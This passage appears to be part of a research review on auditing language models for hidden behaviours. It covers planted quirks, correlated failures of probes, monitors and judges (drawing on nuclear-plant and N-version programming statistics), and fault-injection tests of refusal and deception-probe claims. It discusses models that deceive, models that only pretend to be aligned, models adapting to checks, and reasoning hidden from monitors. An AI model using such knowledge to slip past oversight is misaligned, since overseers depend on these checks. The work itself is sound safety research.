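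Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In every case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This result is relevant because people sometimes defend interpretability tools as sources of ideas to test with other experiments.

### How the planting method changes the result

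Similar tools had helped in auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. Training a model narrowly on one unusual behaviour can leave a concept active even when it is unrelated to the prompt. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the conversation. With natural behaviour, the prompt often already contains the cause, so no unrelated concept stands out.

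In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

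The models still differed greatly in how easily tools revealed the quirk, and a training method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. The source of the training data also affected the results, even when the quirk and training method stayed the same. Changing the order of the data made little difference for the one quirk tested, so chance does not seem to explain the variation.

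To imitate natural development more closely, the team altered some of the original training data and repeated a late stage of training, instead of adding a quirk to a finished model. This often made the quirk harder to find. The team also trained ordinary models on replies from models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1 per cent in the models trained directly.

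Most of the tools' best results also depended on comparing the planted model with its original version. A developer looking for an unknown flaw in a new model usually has no otherwise identical model without the flaw. These experiments used very small models and harmless quirks, so the exact percentages may not apply to deception in larger models. But the experiments are strong evidence against trusting a tool just because it succeeded on models made in only one way.

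### Is failure on planted behaviour informative?

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make a tool's success less impressive. Zhong and colleagues reply that this makes failure more informative. If a tool can't recover a simple rule in a small model trained for the purpose, it is unlikely to do better on a subtle behaviour in a large one.

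That reply assumes planting makes behaviours easier to find, but it may sometimes make them harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined some models from Pando and found that planting had damaged their general abilities. On a test of ordinary conversation, they achieved 85.7 per cent of the original model's score. Their written reasoning had also become easy to distinguish from the original's.

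The team planted the same rules in 80 models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most in the models that regained the most general ability. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain its failure in Pando, although the evidence is only a correlation. The pattern was mixed in another set of models, which had planted biases in medical decisions. Those that had kept more of their original ability revealed a racial bias more clearly but a gender bias less clearly.

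Failure on a planted behaviour is good evidence against a tool if the model otherwise works normally and other tools can find the behaviour. Gradients and relevance patching found useful signals in Pando, so the models contained something to find. The failures in the study by Karvonen and colleagues don't depend on this argument, because nobody had planted those behaviours.

The best way to test whether success carries over is to try one method on both kinds of behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a method that trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has a hidden tendency to behave that way should learn faster than one that doesn't.

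The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3 14B, although the team had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. It also worked on a natural behaviour of Qwen 3.6 35B, which occasionally claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Training only 5 per cent of the adjustable weights produced this behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

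This is encouraging evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural behaviours. But this method changes the model instead of reading its mechanism, and it can only test suspicions the investigator already has. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Other researchers had already discovered the natural behaviours that Kane and colleagues tested, so the method has not yet revealed a new one.

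## Why do redundant safeguards fail together?

Every tool tested on planted behaviours missed some of them, so a developer may prefer to combine several checks rather than trust one. How much this helps depends on how often the checks miss the same cases. Engineers have found that redundant pumps, valves and computers fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

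### A root cause and a coupling factor

Suppose a steam vessel has two relief valves, either of which can release enough pressure to keep it from bursting. A technician sets both valves using a maintenance procedure that gives the wrong opening pressure. When the pressure rises, neither valve opens in time. The root cause of this common-cause failure is the wrong number in the procedure. The coupling factor is the shared procedure, which let one mistake affect both valves. If each valve had had its own procedure, written by a different person, the mistake would probably have disabled only one.

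Wrong settings account for about a third of the common-cause events in US nuclear plants' records from 2006 to 2020, according to *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026). Wishart, Kiper and Beckton question whether these events belong in the records, because a device can drift outside its permitted range and still do its job.

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's analysts, lists four coupling factors to look for: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Using different kinds of equipment removes some of these factors, but seldom all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, an electric pump and a steam-driven pump in the same water system both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft.

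### What a small shared fraction does

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It divides a part's failures into independent ones and shared ones, and assumes that a shared failure disables every part in the group. If *Q* is the probability that a part fails when needed, and β is the fraction of its failures that are shared, then two parts fail together with probability

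[(1 − β)*Q*]² + β*Q*

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures are shared with the other, shared causes add ten joint failures per million demands, so the channels fail together about 11 times as often.

| Number of channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1% of failures are shared |
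|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The third channel adds almost nothing, because the shared causes disable it too. Assuming independence also becomes more misleading as the channels become more reliable. If each channel failed only once in 10,000 demands and β stayed at 1 per cent, two channels would fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

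The beta-factor model has no place for a cause that disables two pumps out of three. The NRC therefore uses the alpha-factor model, which sorts failure events in a group of *m* parts by how many parts each event disabled:

αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of events in which one cause disabled exactly *k* parts. Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 200 events, of which 190 disabled one pump, 7 disabled two and 3 disabled all three. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.035 and α₃ is 0.015. If the plant tests its pumps at staggered times, the probability that all three fail is

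(α₁*Q*)³ + (3/2)(α₁*Q*)(α₂*Q*) + α₃*Q*

If *Q* is one in 1,000, the total is about 15 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the last term, so the result depends on only three recorded events.

### Estimates from nuclear plants

Some causes are much more likely than others to disable more than one redundant component. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest US estimates. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07 per cent over all causes, 1.52 per cent for design errors, 1.94 per cent for human errors and 3.47 per cent for environmental causes. This makes sense, since heat or debris can reach every pump in a room, whereas a worn bearing affects only one.

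These estimates are becoming harder to make because plants report fewer and fewer common-cause events.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Events that disabled the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period covers only four years, but the yearly failure rate has still fallen by 90 per cent. With fewer failures, analysts have less evidence about those that remain. The estimates start from prior values based on many kinds of equipment, and with little new data they stay close to those values. Ma and colleagues expect analysts may need a new method.

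Splitting the events by cause leaves even fewer in each group. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the cause-based estimates had an error factor above 20, the review's cutoff for estimates too uncertain to use. The error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median.

Analysts also have to assign each event a single cause, and the choice can be arbitrary. For example, a pump may fail because moisture from a leaking steam pipe entered its control cabinet, which maintenance staff had left unsealed. Analysts might record the cause as the environment or as human error, and their choice affects the estimates for both causes.

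### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of the same program share all its bugs. To avoid this, Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a voter chooses the majority answer. It is a form of design diversity, the practice of building redundant parts in different ways to avoid shared design mistakes. It gives the expected benefit only if the separate teams make different mistakes.

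*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and the tests differed for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the answers against another program, which earlier researchers had tested on several million.

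The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not just zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

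### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and several former students objected that the programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as their own programs often did. They found no sign that their critics had measured how often the six programs failed together. One of the critics later took part in a NASA experiment with 20 programs that used a method close to the critics'. That experiment measured how often programs failed together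 and also rejected independence.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a joint failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't give an answer has also failed. The better definition depends on whether the system can respond safely when its programs disagree. Railway signals in Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

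Diversity still helped a good deal in the experiment, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three voting programs. With independent failures, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise found clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement about its size.

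### Some inputs are hard for everyone

A mathematical explanation had appeared a year earlier, in work by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. A programmer chosen at random then produces a program that fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two programmers chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability θ(*x*)², so the probability of a joint failure is

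E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise they are correlated, even if the two programmers never communicated, read the same book or attended the same university.

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that one program in ten fails on each of the rest. A single program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their failures were independent.

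Different methods of working might do better. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, recount, Littlewood and Miller argued that varying the development method can make redundant software more dependable. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

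Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the screening. Of these, 27 never failed on a million cases. There were 429 cases on which at least two of the other 21 failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The usual mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent it. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

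Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. The screened programs from one of the five tools, OpenAI's Codex, never failed. Choosing Codex would have helped more than voting on this task, but a developer could not have known which tool was best without running the tests.

### What checks on a language model share

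A developer can train probes on a model's activations, test its behaviour with prepared prompts, have a second model monitor its written reasoning, and have a judge model rate its replies. These checks look more diverse than 27 programs written from one specification, but they can still share coupling factors, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What the checks share | Checks affected | How they could miss the same case |
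|---|---|---|
| Training data | Monitor and judge model | Both learned the same false claim from the web, so neither notices when the model repeats it. |
| Example prompts | Probe and behavioural tests | The developer built both from short conversations, so neither has covered long tasks. |
| The judge that supplies the labels | Probe, monitor and behavioural tests | The judge calls misleading but literally true replies honest, so developers train or adjust every check to pass them. |
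| The assumption that a concept lies along one direction | Linear probes, steering and removal of directions | The model represents some kinds of deception in another way, so all three methods overlook them. |

A shared judge can also hide the joint failures it produces. If the same judge labels the final test set and wrongly labels a deceptive reply as honest, that reply counts as a success for every check that passes it.

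A second check of the same kind may add little to the first. The wording of the training instructions affected deception probes far more than the choice of layer did, so a second probe trained with the same wording at another layer may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

Testing can also make checks more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, if developers adjust every check until it passes the same test set, the remaining misses will tend to be cases the test set lacks.

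### How correlated are models' mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

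*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

The panel's vote was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

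Items on which people disagreed explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's account, because their θ measures difficulty for the population that supplies the answers, and an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. People who review a test set may therefore be poor at spotting the cases that all the models will miss.

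Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

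Probes might do better than judges, since two models could reach the same wrong answer through different internal states. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models. They had pairs of models assess the same factual claims and read each model's verdict in two ways, from its yes-or-no answer and from a linear probe. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the two accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then both accept a false claim with probability

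*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the prediction assuming independence, and the second is what correlation adds. The table shows the averages when the text answers and the probes accepted the same share of claims.

| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Independent prediction | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
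| Error correlation ρ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes made fewer joint errors because each was more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

When misses are rare and equally common in both checks, ρ has almost the same effect as β in the beta-factor model. Values of 0.25 to 0.39 are much larger than the 0.01 to 0.03 estimated for nuclear pumps, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are so different. If two checks each missed one case in 1,000 and ρ were 0.28, both would miss about 281 cases in a million, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent.

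These studies compare different models answering the same questions, and they do not test deception. A developer would instead use a probe, a monitor and a judge on one model's replies. Those methods work from different information, so their errors might be less correlated, but a developer should measure the correlation before relying on them to fail separately.

### Do alignment methods share weaknesses?

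Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about the methods developers use to make models safe in the first place. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that only pretends to be aligned.

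Three methods shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and having a weaker system train a stronger one. All three depend on feedback about a model's outputs and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

Representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations and uses them to change its behaviour, has a different set of weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore suggest combining it with debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. According to their table, however, both techniques fail if the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

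Dung and Mai argue about what could go wrong but did not measure any correlations, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, the table shows no vulnerability to deception or to collusion between models for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis also leaves out monitoring. It is most useful as a list of conditions to test.

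### Measuring joint misses

The most useful figure is the probability that check B misses a case given that check A has missed it. To estimate it, testers run both checks on the same cases, all of which they know to be bad by some other means, and count:

P(B misses | A misses) = (cases both miss) / (cases A misses)

Suppose that, out of 1,000 deceptive replies, safeguard A misses 100, safeguard B misses 80, and both miss 40. B misses only 8 per cent of all the replies but 40 per cent of those that A misses. Together they let through 4 per cent, five times the 0.8 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.39, the same as the average in Kohli's panel.

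The conditional rate is easier to interpret than the correlation. Two checks with different miss rates can't have a correlation of 1, even if one misses everything the other misses. The conditional rate shows how much protection B adds where A has failed.

When testers estimate how often B misses the cases that A misses, the precision depends on how many cases A misses, not on the size of the whole test. If A misses 100 cases and B misses 40 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for B's miss rate on those cases runs from about 30 to 50 per cent. If A missed only 1 per cent of bad cases, testers would need about 10,000 bad cases to collect 100 misses. Even if B caught all 100, they could conclude only that B misses at most about 3 per cent of the cases A misses.

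With three or more checks, testers should count the cases that all of them miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended questions, correlations between pairs of models understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all the models were wrong at once. Similarly, the importance of backup attention heads may appear only when researchers remove several components at once.

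Known bad cases are scarce, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing which claim is true.

This gives a minimum, which can be far below the true figure. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, they are consistent with themselves and with each other, and the error stays hidden. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, but without labels the method could establish only 2 to 11 per cent. The method is least informative about checks that developers have trained to be consistent. It also needs cases with a clear opposite,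 which many deceptive replies lack.

### Random faults and models that adapt

Unlike random hardware faults, a model may adapt to the checks that developers use on it. Any estimate of joint misses is an average over a particular mix of cases, and Eckhardt and Lee assume that this mix stays the same. Adaptation could change the mix, which makes the estimate less certain.

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of inputs were hard, and two programs failed together on one input in 10,000. If two checks failed in the same pattern and the share of hard cases rose to 10 per cent, each would miss one case in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Both would miss the same case once in 1,000 cases, ten times as often, although neither check had changed.

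A low joint miss rate therefore applies only to the model and mix of cases tested. Developers would need to measure it again after any training that might change how the model behaves under the checks, and even the new measurement might underestimate the joint miss rate in later use.

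## What would a fault-injection campaign for a claim about a model look like?

Most of the parts of a fault-injection campaign already exist. Researchers deliberately damage language models, plant behaviours in them and test probes on unfamiliar text, and formal tests of circuits supply some of the statistics. Nobody has established a way to combine such experiments into a campaign with a stated fault model and a coverage figure, so any design for one is still a proposal.

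### What counts as a fault in a model?

One objection is that a language model has no specification. Engineers can call a flipped bit a fault because the design determines what the bit should be. No document lists the neurons that should be active when a model reads a request for a bomb recipe, so it is unclear what would count as a wrong internal state.

Testers can take the specification from the claim itself. If a researcher claims that a direction *r* carries refusal, changing the activation along *r* should stop the model from refusing, and an equal change along another direction should not. In this campaign, the correct service is to refuse every request on a fixed list of dangerous ones. The injected change is the fault, the missing refusal signal is the error, and a dangerous answer is the failure. Testers count how often the claim correctly predicts whether a fault will cause a failure.

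A fault-injection campaign only works if the claim is precise. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some of these claims may only use words such as "encodes" loosely, but testers still need to know which reading to test.

The objection still partly holds. A claim predicts what will happen after a fault, but it doesn't determine which faults a model will encounter, so testers have to justify the faults they choose. They may also disagree about what counts as correct service, for instance whether a model should explain how a famous poisoning worked. Using a fixed list of requests settles this for one campaign, but the results then apply only to similar requests.

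### FARM for refusal and deception

The FARM scheme from hardware testing also works for language models, but its term "activations" can be confusing. In FARM, the word refers to the work a system does during the test, which for a language model means prompts and replies, not the model's internal values. The table applies the scheme to one claim of each kind.

| | Location claim about refusal | Monitoring claim about deception |
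|---|---|---|
| Claim | Direction *r* carries the refusal of dangerous requests. | A probe flags replies that contradict what the model represents as true. |
| Faults | Changes to the activation along *r*, equal changes along other directions, further training | Further training of the model, new topics and longer tasks, mistakes in the probe |
| Activations | Dangerous requests that the model normally refuses, and harmless ones | Deceptive and honest replies |
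| Readouts | Whether the model refuses, answers or produces nonsense, and the activation along *r* | The probe's score and whether it exceeds the threshold |
| Measures | Share of refusals that become coherent answers, for *r* and for other directions | Share of deceptive replies flagged, and share of honest replies flagged |
| Refuted if | Many refusals survive the change along *r*, or other directions remove them too | Misses or false alarms clearly exceed the stated limits under any listed fault |

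The monitoring campaign closely resembles tests of reactor protection systems. A deceptive reply replaces the simulated accident, and the faults are things that might stop the probe from flagging it. Coverage is the probability that the probe still flags a deceptive reply, given that one of these faults has occurred.

Testers need a way to identify deceptive replies that doesn't rely on the probe. Models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, can supply some of these replies. Labels based only on a model's written reasoning miss any lie the model didn't write about, and relying on them is becoming riskier. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has made monitoring of internal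 activations a priority.

Several studies already contain large parts of this design. Arditi and colleagues had the prompts, readouts and measures for a refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson compared such directions with random ones, and Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models with further training. These studies mostly lack a list of faults drawn up in advance and a measure of how often the same experiments would have exposed a false claim.

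### Choosing the faults

The possible faults range from a change to one activation to a new round of training.

| Fault | What testers do | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set a component's output to zero | The component may never produce zero in normal use |
| Mean ablation | Set the output to its average over many prompts | The average may never occur either |
| Resampling | Copy in the output from another prompt | Whatever the two prompts share stays in place |
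| Graded change | Move the output in steps towards its value on another prompt | The effect may change between or beyond the steps |
| Small weight changes | Round the model's weights or add slight noise | Random noise may miss a change that matters |
| Further training | Train the model on new material and repeat the tests | Training alters many things at once |
| Shifted inputs | Use other languages, lengths, formats or topics | Testers may not think of the shift that matters |
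| Probe faults | Mislabel examples, move the threshold or read the wrong layer | Real mistakes may be harder to notice |

Ablation, resampling and graded changes act on a component while the model runs, so they suit location claims. A graded change also shows whether a single large ablation has pushed the component outside its natural range.

Weight changes, further training and shifted inputs are closer to what happens after release. Developers round weights to save memory, update their models, and can't control what users type. A claim that was true of a model at release may no longer hold after an update a few months later.

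In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which gives some hope that a claim about those neurons could survive an update. But most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testers who only asked the model questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. After any training that seems to remove a behaviour, testers should therefore try to bring it back, for example with a little more training on related material.

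Injecting faults into probes tests whether developers would notice a broken monitor. The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found in published code shows that such mistakes happen. In a campaign, one team could break some of the probes in a set, and another could run its usual acceptance test on all of them. The test's coverage is the share of broken probes that the second team rejects.

Injecting hardware bit errors, as tools such as LLMFI do, tests whether a model tolerates hardware faults, not whether claims about its mechanisms are true. A model may tolerate nearly all of these flips even if every published claim about its refusal mechanism is false, and a flip that makes one number enormous may break a model for which the claims are true. Bit flips are useful here only as one source of small weight changes.

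### Keeping the damage realistic

A model whose activations leave their natural range may fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) explains why resampling is usually the better choice. When researchers claim that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no information the task needs, not that it could output anything, since a huge number would wreck the model. Resampling tests this claim by replacing the output with what the component produces on another input chosen at random. The component really produces the new value, but that value is unrelated to the current input.

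Resampling doesn't completely remove the problem. If one component gets its value from a harmless request while the others process a dangerous one, each value is normal, but the combination may never occur in ordinary use.

The choice of ablation can even reverse a result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared knocking out a proposed circuit with knocking out larger parts of the model. On two tasks in GPT-2 small, when they copied in activations from prompts with the key words changed, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

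A campaign therefore needs controls. Testers should first confirm that the fault took effect, as the Delta-4 team did with current sensors. Canby, Davies and colleagues, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures for this: how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, and how little it changes other properties. They found a trade-off between the two and combine them in a harmonic mean. For example, an intervention that scores 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.5 for leaving other properties alone gets

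2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64

Changing matched random components shows how much damage any similar change would do. The layer and the size of the change should match, but this may not be enough. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a change of the same size can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Testers could include directions calculated from random pairs of ordinary prompts, because activations are more likely to vary naturally along these directions.

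A model can stop refusing only because the intervention has broken it. This happened when removing one direction from GPT-OSS-20B made it produce nonsense. Testers should therefore count a refusal as removed only if the model gives a coherent answer, and they should check that it still handles harmless requests.

Known positives are models in which testers have made the claim false on purpose. For a refusal claim, they might train a copy of the model to refuse some requests by a second route that doesn't use *r*. If the claim also passes the campaign's tests on this copy, its passing on the original is weak evidence. This step resembles mutation testing.

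### Which part should testers break?

*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists neurons, directions, attention heads and whole layers among the components that researchers can ablate. Neurons and heads are parts of the model, but researchers have to calculate a direction or a learned feature, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, so an experiment on either also depends on how they calculated it.

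Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata accepts that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job.

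A month later, Anthropic published similar findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had earlier found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so a circuit made of neurons need not be larger than one made of those features.

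Neurons suit fault injection because testers can specify the fault exactly. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so removing it has a known direct effect, and another team can repeat the experiment without training a second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a fault-injection test on neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. The researchers then ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with those a model predicted from the description. The replacement undid 73 per cent of the damage they considered reversible.

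However, breaking one neuron at a time may reveal little. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's neuron activations to zero, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the number of neurons left to test grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose about twentyfold.

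Evidence from image models also counts against using neurons to explain a model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were less complete and harder to interpret when they used neurons than when they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata attributes some of the confusion in another early image model to its architecture, so this result may not carry over to current language models.

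Testers can start before the debate is settled by breaking the component that the claim names and then repeating the test with another kind of component. For a refusal direction, they could first remove the direction, then separately resample the outputs of the neurons and heads that contribute most to it. If refusal stops in both tests, two faults with different side effects support the claim. If it stops only when the direction is removed, other components may also write along that direction, or the removal may have pushed the model into an unnatural state.

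### Testing an explanation by replacement

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by making every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. Suppose a small network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results and C does nothing relevant. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), testers can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace C's activation with its activation on any input. The method makes all these replacements together, working back from the output to the input, then measures how well the network performs.

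Redwood Research tried this on a network that classifies whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. One explanation, that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, preserved 93 per cent of the network's performance. When the researchers added details about how the heads obtained that information, the figure fell to 72 per cent, so some of the details were wrong or incomplete. They also studied how a small language model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simple explanation preserved 35 per cent of the performance, and a version that included more routes for information preserved 86 per cent.

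A similar test of refusal would be demanding. At some layer, testers would keep the value along *r* from a dangerous request and take everything else from a harmless one. If only the value along *r* matters at that layer, the model should still refuse.

The method can accept a wrong explanation. If every dangerous request in the data is also long, it can't distinguish a component that detects danger from one that detects length. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes another problem, in which the altered network does better on some inputs and worse on others, and the differences offset each other in the average. Testers should compare results prompt by prompt as well as on average.

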